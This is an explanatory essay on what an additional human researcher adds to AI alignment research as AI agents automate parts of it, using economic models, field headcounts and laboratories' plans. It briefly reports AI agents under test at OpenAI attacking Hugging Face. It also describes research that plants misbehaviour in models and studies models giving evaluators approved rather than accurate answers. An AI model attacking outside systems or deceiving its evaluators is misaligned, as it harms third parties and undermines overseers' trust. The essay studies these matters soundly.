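# Human and automated labour in AI alignment research: what one more researcher adds

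## The question, and what counts as alignment research

AI alignment research is technical work to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Checking matters because a model that gave honest answers throughout its training may behave differently in a situation its trainers never tried, and they need to find out before its users do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, splits the work in roughly this way on *Alignment*, its alignment team's page. One heading covers the methods, environments and datasets that train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and another covers evaluation and oversight.

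Alignment research is narrower than AI safety, which usually also includes AI policy and protection against misuse. Many counts of researchers use the broader category. Alignment research also differs from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, but the boundary is blurry in practice because much of the work in both fields consists of training models and running experiments on them.

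### Four kinds of work

People who disagree about whether machines can do alignment research are often thinking of different parts of it, so an example of each part is useful.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive. Somebody has to write software that loads the trained model, asks it a set of test questions, scores the answers, and keeps the questions hidden from whoever designs the method. This is an engineering task. It may be tedious, but a competent colleague can tell whether the software works.

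An open-ended experiment leaves researchers more to decide. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes one in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, then test whether the company's own detection techniques catch it. They must choose which misbehaviour to plant, how well to hide it, and what to conclude if the techniques catch one planted fault and miss another.

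Eliciting latent knowledge is an example of a conceptual problem. A model may hold accurate information about a situation and still give the answer that its evaluators are likely to approve. The problem is how to train the model to report the information it holds when the evaluators cannot check the answer themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner counted this among the hard-to-supervise tasks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. These tasks have no clear criterion of success, and human judgement on them is unreliable.

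Finally, there are safety judgements. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. Someone had to decide when the safeguards were good enough to resume training. Experiments can inform that decision but not settle it, because it depends on how a system will behave under conditions that nobody has yet observed.

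### Average and marginal return

The average return to research labour is total progress divided by the number of people. The marginal return is the extra progress from adding one more person, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a field of 100 researchers completes 200 useful projects a year, an average of two each. When a 101st researcher joins, the total rises only to 200.5, because others are already working on the most promising ideas, the computing budget stays the same, and experienced colleagues lose time to supervising the newcomer. The marginal return is half a project, a quarter of the average, even though the newcomer may be as able as everyone else.

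The example changes if the same 100 people use AI agents to produce 2,000 candidate results a year but have time to verify only 200. A newcomer who only verifies, and gets through ten results a year, raises the verified total to 210. The marginal return is now five times the average of two per person. If the agents could also verify results reliably, the newcomer would add almost nothing.

When there are too few verifiers, people and agents are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. When agents can verify as well, the two are substitutes, and more of one lowers the value of the other. Both can hold at once for different parts of alignment research. An agent that writes evaluation software as well as an engineer may reduce the demand for engineers and, by producing more results, increase the demand for people who can interpret them.

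A funder who learns that alignment researchers have achieved a great deal has learned about the average. Whether to pay for another post depends on the margin, and there the matter comes down to three questions:

- Is the field short of people and money?
- What could additional people produce before the handover, the point at which AI systems do most alignment research and people mainly set goals and check results?
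- Does automated research replace human researchers, or does it make them more valuable?

The answers depend on each other. A shortage of people today matters less if AI systems will soon take over the research and redo the work those people would have done. It matters more if the handover can only go well once people have solved certain problems, such as how to tell whether an automated researcher's work is sound.

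### Where the plan to automate came from

Some staff at the AI laboratories proposed early on that automating alignment research should be the main route to a solution. In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published an essay called *A minimal viable product for alignment* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. People would only have to build this system, which could then help to find a complete solution.

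Leike wrote that alignment research suffered mainly from a lack of talent, as his team had more ideas and projects than people to pursue them. If machines could do parts of the work, organisations could make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. Machines also work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Leike thought it was generally easier to judge an idea than to come up with one, so people could pick the best of a hundred, or a million, machine-generated proposals.

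The argument depends mostly on that last premise. If people cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one that looks good, a million proposals leave them worse off. Leike answered that the same inability would also hold back proposals written by humans. This is true, but it does not fully resolve the problem, because automation creates more to check, and its mistakes are less familiar than the human errors that researchers have long practice in spotting.

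Automating alignment research also looks circular, because someone has to align the automated researcher before anyone can trust its work on alignment. Leike replied that the first system need not exceed the best human experts or act in the outside world, so it should be easier to align than later systems. He conceded that a system that speeds up alignment research is similar to one that speeds up AI research in general, and that the general speed-up might be larger. But he expected machine-learning research to become automated in any case, so he did not think that work on an alignment version would change the overall pace much.

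OpenAI adopted the plan on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the strategy as working out how to build a trustworthy AI that can do alignment research at a human level, then using it to solve the remaining problems. To build that AI, the team would develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to evaluate, check the resulting model for problematic behaviour and problematic internal workings, and test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models. For this work, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years.

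The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that its computing budget never came near the promised 20%, that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and that the shortage stymied its more ambitious ideas. One said nobody had ever specified how to calculate the 20%. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly at the time that his team had sometimes been struggling for compute. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

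If Kahn's sources are right, a 26th member would have had to wait for chips along with the others. An employer can have too few researchers for the problem it has chosen and still gain little from hiring one more, because something else, such as chips, is scarcer.

### What the laboratories plan now

Leike moved to Anthropic, but the idea outlasted the team. In autumn 2025, The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist at OpenAI, had set out a timetable for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run independent projects, by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few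 days. It kept the March 2028 date for the automated researcher and added that such a system could also be a safety or alignment researcher.

Descriptions of the 2028 system differ on how much it would leave to people. The Decoder's report describes it as fully autonomous. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI's September statement describes a researcher that works under human supervision. This difference affects the value of an additional human researcher, because an automated researcher that needs supervision creates work for human supervisors.

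OpenAI also admits that it does not know how to safely reach AI systems that develop their own successors, and that it cannot assume alignment work will keep pace. Its November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration*, reports that the documented workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other work. This fits the view that people and AI agents are complements, but it fits equally well with a company reacting to an accident, since growth picked up markedly after the Hugging Face incident. A count of workweeks also does not measure what the additional people produced.

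Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating alignment research is increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace, because AI systems now help to build their successors. Anthropic calls the AI agents in its experiments automated alignment researchers, or AARs. They propose methods, run experiments and report results with little or no human direction.

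The pressure may be rising. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #193*, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing that precedes a sale of shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal reasons to list risks broadly in such filings, so the statement is weak evidence about timing. It also concerns AI progress as a whole, and alignment could lag.

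By late November 2026, the word "handover" had become contentious. In *AI #196*, Zvi describes critics who accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI systems, and a long public reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zvi himself thinks the company has no plan. The critics mean handing over control of society, which goes far beyond handing over research. A laboratory could let AI systems do most of its alignment research and still have people decide what to train and what to release. OpenAI says its people still make those decisions. It is an open question whether they could keep making them well once they no longer did the research behind them.

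### Why no single measure of progress exists

All three questions are about progress in alignment, and nobody has a unit for it. When OpenAI set its four-year goal in 2023, it added in a footnote that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community, so meeting the goal required expert agreement. Experts disagree about how hard alignment will be, and so about how much remains to be done.

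The systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so researchers study stand-ins, and what they can score depends on the stand-in they choose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The company picked this problem because it has one objective score, and it says that most alignment problems are not as neat.

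Failures are easier to count than successes. Researchers can use public benchmarks to show that a new method lowers the rate of deception, flattery of the user's opinions, or compliance with disguised harmful requests. These benchmarks cover only failures that somebody has already thought of and learned to test. Chen and colleagues, who worked with such benchmarks, write that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds progress towards aligned AI. They gave a later version of their paper a more cautious title, which omits the word "reliably" and includes the claim that researchers "Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures".

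Counting activity does not solve this problem. OpenAI can record how much code its researchers write and how many experiments they run, but it warns that these figures are easy to gather and hard to interpret. As agents take over some steps, the remaining steps take up more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace of research, so the amount of code can double without anything else doubling.

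Attempts to measure research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and methods are worth pursuing, run into a similar difficulty. Anthropic has a benchmark of taste in AI safety research called TASTE. In *AI #195*, Zvi notes that once a shortcut is removed from the benchmark, the scores of newer models decline, in some cases to below chance. This could mean that the models' taste is getting worse. Zvi suggests that the models and the people who wrote the answer key may instead have different philosophies of research, in which case the score measures agreement with those people.

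The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a related question. Economic models estimate how output should respond to more people or computing power, under assumptions the modeller must supply. Counts of researchers and funding show how large the field is, though even a small field may have run out of good openings for newcomers. Employers can describe whom they fail to hire and what a good hire is worth to them, but they have an interest in a larger pool of applicants. Controlled comparisons test AI agents and human researchers on the same problem, so far only on problems with a score. Records of everyday research cover messier tasks but provide no comparison. Analysis of which results people can check helps in judging how far the agents' successes will carry over to conceptual problems and safety judgements. Forecasts estimate when AI will take over the research, and therefore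 the longest that a researcher hired today could be useful.

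## What economic models say about adding researchers

Economists have long studied what extra researchers produce, mostly in order to explain economic growth. Their main tool is a production function, a formula that relates the amount of research labour to the amount of progress. A simple and common version is

P = c · L^λ

Here P is progress per year and L is the number of researchers. The constant c covers everything else that affects progress, such as computing power and earlier discoveries. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles, because some researchers repeat each other's work and all spend more time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

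### From the exponent to the marginal return

The average return, P/L, is c · L^(λ−1). The marginal return, the derivative of P with respect to L, is λ · c · L^(λ−1). So the marginal return is λ times the average, whatever the size of the field. In the invented field, where 100 researchers average two projects each and the 101st adds half a project, λ would be 0.25.

One estimate puts the present number of full-time researchers at around 600. Doubling that number would multiply progress by 1.32 if λ is 0.4 (2^0.4 = 1.32) and by 1.62 if λ is 0.7. The second 600 researchers would therefore add 32% or 62% of what the first 600 produce. Each additional researcher adds less as the field grows. With 1,200 in place, the next one would add 26% of the average contribution of the original 600 if λ is 0.4, and 57% if λ is 0.7.

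Charles Jones's 1995 growth model includes a second effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the model as P = L^λ · A^(1−β), where A is the stock of knowledge. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last, because people tend to find the easier ideas first. The exponent λ describes crowding among researchers working at the same time, while β describes how ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Either effect could explain a discouraging record of progress.

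For a field with a fixed goal, β affects how much work remains, but the fraction of time a larger team saves depends only on λ, since the time needed is proportional to L^(−λ). If λ is 1, four times as many people finish in a quarter of the time. If λ is 0.4, they still need 57% of the original time.

A harsher assumption is that returns are logarithmic, with P = c · ln L. Each doubling of the field then adds the same amount of progress, whereas under the power formula each doubling multiplies progress by the same factor. The marginal return is c/L, so one more person adds ten times as much to a field of 60 as to a field of 600. The ratio of marginal to average return is 1/ln L, which is 0.16 at 600 researchers and shrinks as the field grows. Returns can be logarithmic when only the best idea counts. If idea quality is exponentially distributed, so that outstanding ideas are rare, the expected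 quality of the best idea grows roughly with the logarithm of the number tried.

| Assumption | Progress after doubling 600 researchers | Next person's addition, as a share of the average | Time needed with four times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 2.00 times | 100% | 25% |
| λ = 0.7 | 1.62 times | 70% | 38% |
| λ = 0.4 | 1.32 times | 40% | 57% |
| λ = 0.2 | 1.15 times | 20% | 76% |
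| Logarithmic | 1.11 times | 16% | 82% |

The second and third columns start from a field of 600. The range is wide enough to change a funder's decision. A funder who requires one more researcher to achieve at least half the present average would pay for the grant at λ = 0.7 but not at λ = 0.4.

### Where estimates of λ come from

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known source of data on research productivity, compares research effort with the rate of progress in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that a constant research effort no longer produces a constant rate of improvement. People often cite the result as evidence that extra researchers add little, but it does not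 separate crowding from the depletion of easy ideas.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 rather than estimating it, checked whether their main results held at 3/4, and wrote that economists have no consensus on the right value. One economist they cite considers a λ above 1, because researchers can also help each other. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. Trying to double a field within a year would cause more duplication and draw in less talented people than doubling it more slowly. This matters for alignment because many people who want more researchers want them quickly.

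Other economists have tried to estimate λ directly. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, which would mean that doubling a field's size produces only 15% more progress. They found some publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results, and higher values of λ in studies that measured research effort by labour, the relevant measure for hiring decisions. The studies cover knowledge production across countries and industries, and alignment research may differ from all of them.

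Software research looks like a closer comparison. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the returns to research in several areas of software. They obtained 0.825 for computer chess, where the data are best, and a 90% interval of 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning. These figures measure the ratio λ/β, the long-run growth in performance for each percentage point of growth in research effort, rather than λ itself. A ratio of 0.8 fits λ = 0.8 with β = 1, or λ = 0.4 with β = 0.5. Erdil and colleagues say that even the chess estimate is fragile because they could not correct for reverse causation. For example, programmers may join a project because it is already advancing fast.

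Nobody has estimated λ for alignment. An estimate would require a long record of both effort and progress, but the record of effort is short and progress in alignment has no unit. People also enter the field in response to events. For example, OpenAI added alignment staff faster after the Hugging Face incident. An analyst who saw more people and more visible failures in the same months could wrongly conclude that the extra people had made things worse.

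An easier way to estimate the effects of adding researchers or computing power is to ask research managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computing power, with twice the computing power and the same researchers, and with both doubled. The answers would be guesses, but the managers see the daily obstacles. Alignment managers could answer the same questions.

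In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem and a fixed period, to see at what size the additional agents mostly duplicate work. The fixed period helps to separate this crowding from the depletion of ideas. On an alignment problem with a score, the experiment would give a numerical estimate of crowding among agents on that problem, but people might crowd each other more or less than agents do.

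Trammell also disputes the formula itself. Under P = c · L^λ, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. He gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers using today's tools could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research labour a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and recombining work raise the ceiling. Once a field reaches the ceiling, one more researcher adds nothing, whatever λ was below it. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, and that the ceiling will matter more once AI systems make research labour plentiful.

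### The argument that alignment researchers do not stack

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, argued in the post *A note about differential technological development* that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that making a team of highly skilled researchers four times as large does not cut the time it needs to about a quarter. In the production function, his claim implies that λ is well below 1.

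Soares's argument depends on what kind of researcher is scarce. He was thinking of people able to lead research, rather than people who carry out a programme someone else has designed. In his experience, such people each led in a different direction, so one more of them started another programme and did little to speed up the existing ones. He had tried several ways of getting them to pursue one direction together and finish much sooner, but had failed. He concluded that alignment requires a good deal of serial time, meaning calendar time that a field cannot reduce by hiring.

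One commenter objected that nobody should have expected stacking, since a million people can't build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people can, and large software projects are no different. This is a fair criticism of the standard that Soares set. In the table above, a team four times as large still needs 38% of the original time even at λ = 0.7, a respectable value. But his practical conclusion still holds, because if λ is as low as 0.2, the larger team saves only about a quarter of the time, whether or not other fields have the same problem.

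The commenter also doubted the evidence from failed attempts, because running a large group takes management skill that good researchers don't necessarily have. Even successful managers fail repeatedly before they learn it. On this view, Soares measured how well a few researchers could organise their colleagues, and λ might be higher in a field that hired experienced research managers. This seems plausible for experimental work, where a manager can divide a project into runs and comparisons. It is less clear for conceptual problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which are hard partly because nobody knows what their parts are.

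The last part of the reply is that adding researchers can help even though they don't speed up each other's work, because if many independent groups each try their own idea, one of them may succeed. Suppose 100 independent lines of research each have a 1% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with 200 lines it is 87%. The 101st line adds 0.37 percentage points, a little over half the average contribution of the first hundred.

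So adding people can have a substantial return even if λ is near zero for the speed of any one programme. But the calculation assumes that the lines of research are independent. If all 100 groups rely on the same false assumption about how future AI systems will work, they will all fail, and so will a 101st group that relies on it. This favours newcomers who bring a different approach over those who join the most popular one. The calculation also doesn't address whether any of the lines can finish before its results are needed.

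### Very unequal researchers

Researchers are interchangeable in the production function, but in practice some produce many times as much as others. This difference alone can make the marginal return lower than the average return.

A shortage of exceptional researchers can look like crowding to an economist who fits the simple formula. Suppose 100 researchers never get in each other's way, and five of them produce 20 useful results a year each while the other 95 produce one each. The total is 195 and the average is 1.95. If employers have already found all the exceptional researchers, the next hire adds one result, about half the average. The same happens with a smoother distribution. If the best researcher produces one unit and the nth best produces 1/√n, total output grows approximately with the square root of the headcount, just as it would with λ = 0.5.

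Bloom and colleagues calculate an "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that less talented, lower-paid recruits count for less. The method works if pay reflects research output. In alignment, pay may not reflect output, because a commercial laboratory and a small non-profit can pay very different salaries for similar work.

The expected output of a new researcher depends heavily on whether employers can recognise exceptional people in advance. If they cannot, exceptional people may still be outside the field, and a newcomer drawn at random from a pool like the existing one has an expected output of 1.95 results, the full average. Most hires would produce less than that, since 19 out of 20 would each produce only one result. A funder who supports 20 such people should expect about half of their combined output to come from one of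 them, so it would be a mistake to judge the programme by its median participant or to stop it after a few ordinary hires.

The remedy for a field's low apparent λ also depends on the cause. Better coordination reduces duplication but does not fix a shortage of talent, which calls for search and training. A funder cannot tell from headcount alone which remedy the field needs.

### When AI does part of the work

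AI labour complicates the calculation because it can raise or lower the value of a human researcher. A standard way to show both effects is

P = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(λ/ρ)

H is human labour and M is AI labour, measured in the same units. The new parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and only their sum matters. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes P = (H · M)^(λ/2), so neither produces anything without the other. Negative values of ρ describe work that needs the two in more nearly fixed proportions.

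More AI labour changes the value of the next human researcher's work in two ways. It crowds the field, which lowers the value of everyone's work. It also makes the work that people do differently from AI relatively scarcer, which raises the value of that work. The second effect is larger when ρ is below λ, so people and AI are then complements. When ρ is above λ, they are substitutes.

Suppose λ = 0.7 and there are 600 human researchers, with AI labour equal to another 600. If AI labour then grows tenfold and AI systems are perfect substitutes for human researchers, the contribution of one more person falls to 60% of what it was. If ρ is near zero instead, that contribution rises to 2.24 times what it was.

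For a researcher who is a perfect substitute for AI labour, the problem is worse than even a fall to 60% suggests, because an employer compares contribution with price. If AI systems do the same work for a tenth of a salary, the employer will buy AI labour first. Even with no crowding (λ = 1), such a researcher might not be hired, despite adding as much as before.

Whole jobs are rarely pure substitutes or pure complements, because most research projects mix tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a continuous range of tasks, including some that only people can do and others that AI can also do. In the model, the supply of researchers and of chips to run AI systems is fixed. When AI takes over a task in this kind of model, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks.

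Suppose a researcher needs ten months for a project, with seven spent writing code, running experiments and analysing data, and three spent choosing the question and judging the results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, that part takes 0.7 months and the whole project takes 3.7, so the researcher works 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take three months, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3 times.

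Each additional researcher now completes 2.7 times as many projects as before. In this respect, AI strengthens the case for hiring people. The increase applies to researchers who can do the remaining three months of work, not to those who can do only the other seven, because a much faster machine can now do that work.

The 2.7-fold increase is in projects completed, some of which will duplicate each other. If the field's progress follows L^λ, making everyone 2.7 times faster has the same effect as having 2.7 times as many people, and the marginal return to a person rises by a factor of 2.7^λ, which is 2.0 at λ = 0.7 and 1.5 at λ = 0.4. The newcomer also gets the full speed-up only if there is computing power for another set of agents and experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting enough for the staff it already had.

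Cunningham and colleagues model a bottleneck of the same form. Their training process has two necessary parts, and AI reduces the compute needed for only one. At first this helps a lot, but eventually the other part accounts for nearly all of the compute and progress stalls. In the ten-month project, judgement and the choice of question took 30% of the time before AI and take 81% afterwards. A tool that made people 10% faster at those tasks would now save about four times as much time as one that made the automated part another 10% faster.

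The model covers AI research in general, without treating alignment separately, and includes human labour as one of several possible bottlenecks. In the model, AI progress could speed up by itself, without more people or chips, if three numbers multiply to more than one: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. Estimates from existing data are about 1 for the first and about 6.5 for the third. The second must then exceed 0.15, so a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

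Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point on the index. They took Anthropic engineers' report that AI made them four times as productive and spread that increase over 16 points of improvement. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain over that period was probably smaller, though they also think it has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

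Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to bring larger gains in work that is easy to verify. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with a harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If alignment research has a larger share of fruit out of the robot's reach than capabilities research does, AI will speed it up less. That difference would make human alignment researchers more valuable and also leave them less time to do their work.

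People may also add something by being different from the machines. Trammell points out that copies of one model share biases, so a hundred of them can all miss the same thing. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the calculation with independent lines of research, a hundred copies that share a blind spot could count as little more than one line, and a person with another view could count as a second. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, which would reduce this advantage.

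### Alignment work that also speeds up capabilities

The calculations so far leave out a possible harm from alignment research, some of which also makes AI systems more capable or more useful and so may bring dangerous systems closer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, an undated blog post, researchers proposed the method in 2017, and about five years later it proved a crucial ingredient in making language models useful. The post predicts that automated researchers will likewise need alignment techniques before anyone can rely on them.

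*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. A researcher who solves such a problem may therefore advance capabilities as well as reduce danger.

Adding a researcher can set alignment back on net if their work also speeds up AI capabilities. This estimate again uses a field of 600 and assumes that the only harm from faster capabilities is lost time for alignment research. At λ = 0.4, one more researcher adds in a year what the whole field produces in about six hours, so the net return is negative if that person's work brings dangerous systems forward by more than six hours. The threshold is even lower if AI tools make the field more productive in the last months before those systems arrive, because each lost hour then means more lost research.

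But one person rarely advances an industry by six hours. If 20,000 people worked on capabilities, to take an illustrative figure, the average one would advance the field by at most 26 minutes in a year. An alignment researcher would need to have about 13 times that effect on capabilities to undo their own contribution. Most alignment projects probably fall well short of this, though a few, such as RLHF, may have far exceeded it. The objection therefore applies more to particular lines of research than to hiring in general. It also depends on what the person would otherwise have done, because someone who leaves capabilities research for alignment also reduces the labour going into capabilities.

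Computing power works in a similar way. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes that the pace of capabilities research varies with the square root of its computing power, so moving a tenth of that power to safety would slow capabilities research by about 5%, which could offset some spillover from the safety work. If the chips came from customers instead, capabilities research would continue at its original pace, and any spillover would speed it up. Among the rules that Gan tests, committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities.

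The usual reply to the spillover objection is to choose work that helps future systems more than present ones. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* recommends benchmarks that measure alignment and resist deliberate cheating, along with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It concedes that a good benchmark could also help developers improve today's products, but considers the benefit to later systems more important. Nobody has measured either benefit, and the history of RLHF suggests caution, because its commercial value took five years to become clear.

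## How many people and how much money the field has

The estimate of about 600 full-time researchers comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). McAleese listed the organisations he could find that work on technical AI safety, noted the year each one started, and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The staff estimates are what he calls intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's team page, its employees on LinkedIn and its published work. The list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. A second list, of organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy, has about 500 FTEs. His estimates for 2022 were 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in the second group.

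The technical list covers more than alignment research. About 100 of the 604 people work at three organisations that specialise in testing models: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Apollo Research. Testing for deception is part of alignment research, but testing for dangerous skills is not. Another 48 work for training programmes and shared research centres, and 21 for groups that specialise in AI security. The active organisations that McAleese puts under theory or agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) have only 12 people in total. Other organisations employ theorists, but conceptual work clearly has far fewer people than experimental work.

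McAleese fitted exponential curves to his data and found growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% in technical organisations. For the FTE curve, he counted every organisation at its present size from the year it started, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 people from 2010 onwards. The curve therefore reflects when organisations started but not how they grew. One reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. An overestimate for the early years would make the growth rate too low. His totals of 300 and 600 imply growth of 26% a year, but the later list includes more organisations, so some of that increase may come from a more thorough search.

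Other estimates of growth are similar. Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the notes to a yearly survey of technical AI safety, gives around 20% a year without explaining the figure. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers at about 100 in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times that in 2025, which works out to 29% growth a year. These estimates may not be independent of McAleese's work.

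His count also stops in September 2025, so it omits organisations that started later that year. In spring 2026, people who track hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable count for that year. At 21% growth, the technical list would have reached about 730 FTEs by September 2026.

The non-technical total is less reliable, because many non-technical organisations spend only part of their time on AI safety and McAleese had to guess the fraction. He put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. In 2022, a reader made the same objection to his earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, and argued for about 55 non-technical researchers instead of 100.

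### Who is missing

Most critics of the technical list think its total is too low. McAleese estimates 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and judged their size partly from research agendas and publications. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese accepts that he may have underestimated the numbers at these companies, and that he may have left out many staff who work on safety some of the time.

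A count from March 2026 is much higher. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of a Bloomberg column, reports a count of 373 people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The companies had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai used a wide definition of safety work that covered security and protecting users' mental health, and it included temporary fellows and bug bounty participants. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a better one.

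Mentat, an anonymous digest and a weak source, puts about 200 of the 373 people Glass.ai counted at the three companies at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 15. If that is right, the two counts must differ mainly because of how safety work is defined. Replacing McAleese's figures for the three companies with Glass.ai's would raise his total to about 890, but that total would mix two definitions.

University researchers are harder to find. McAleese includes about 15 university groups, but many academics do safety research outside any organisation labelled as AI safety. He agrees that he would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who splits their time between alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. One academic therefore suggested calling the result the number of people who work at AI safety organisations, which is a fair description of what McAleese counted.

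Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up. In 2022 he thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 data put the number above 100. The reader reasoned that if every count misses people who turn up in the next one, the true number for 2025 is probably 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's figure, or between 900 and 1,200 researchers. But the figures for past years rose partly because the method changed. The 2022 count assumed that organisations start with one person and grow steadily, while the 2025 count gives them their full staff from the start, which makes the earlier totals larger.

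The largest estimates use broader definitions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which it defines as adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. Most of them are in the post-training teams of AI companies, which turn a raw language model into a usable product. Their work, such as RLHF, serves both alignment and capabilities. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, a much broader category than alignment.

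The headcount also affects estimates of the marginal return, which is a fixed share of the average return per researcher. If the true headcount is 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's count, calculations that start from 600 researchers overstate the marginal return by the same percentage, unless the missing people also made progress that nobody had counted.

### Comparison with capabilities research

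The 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found make up 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people at the four companies. This percentage is a poor measure of how research effort is split between safety and capabilities, because many of the 11,000 presumably work in sales, law or administration. Some of the 373 don't do research either.

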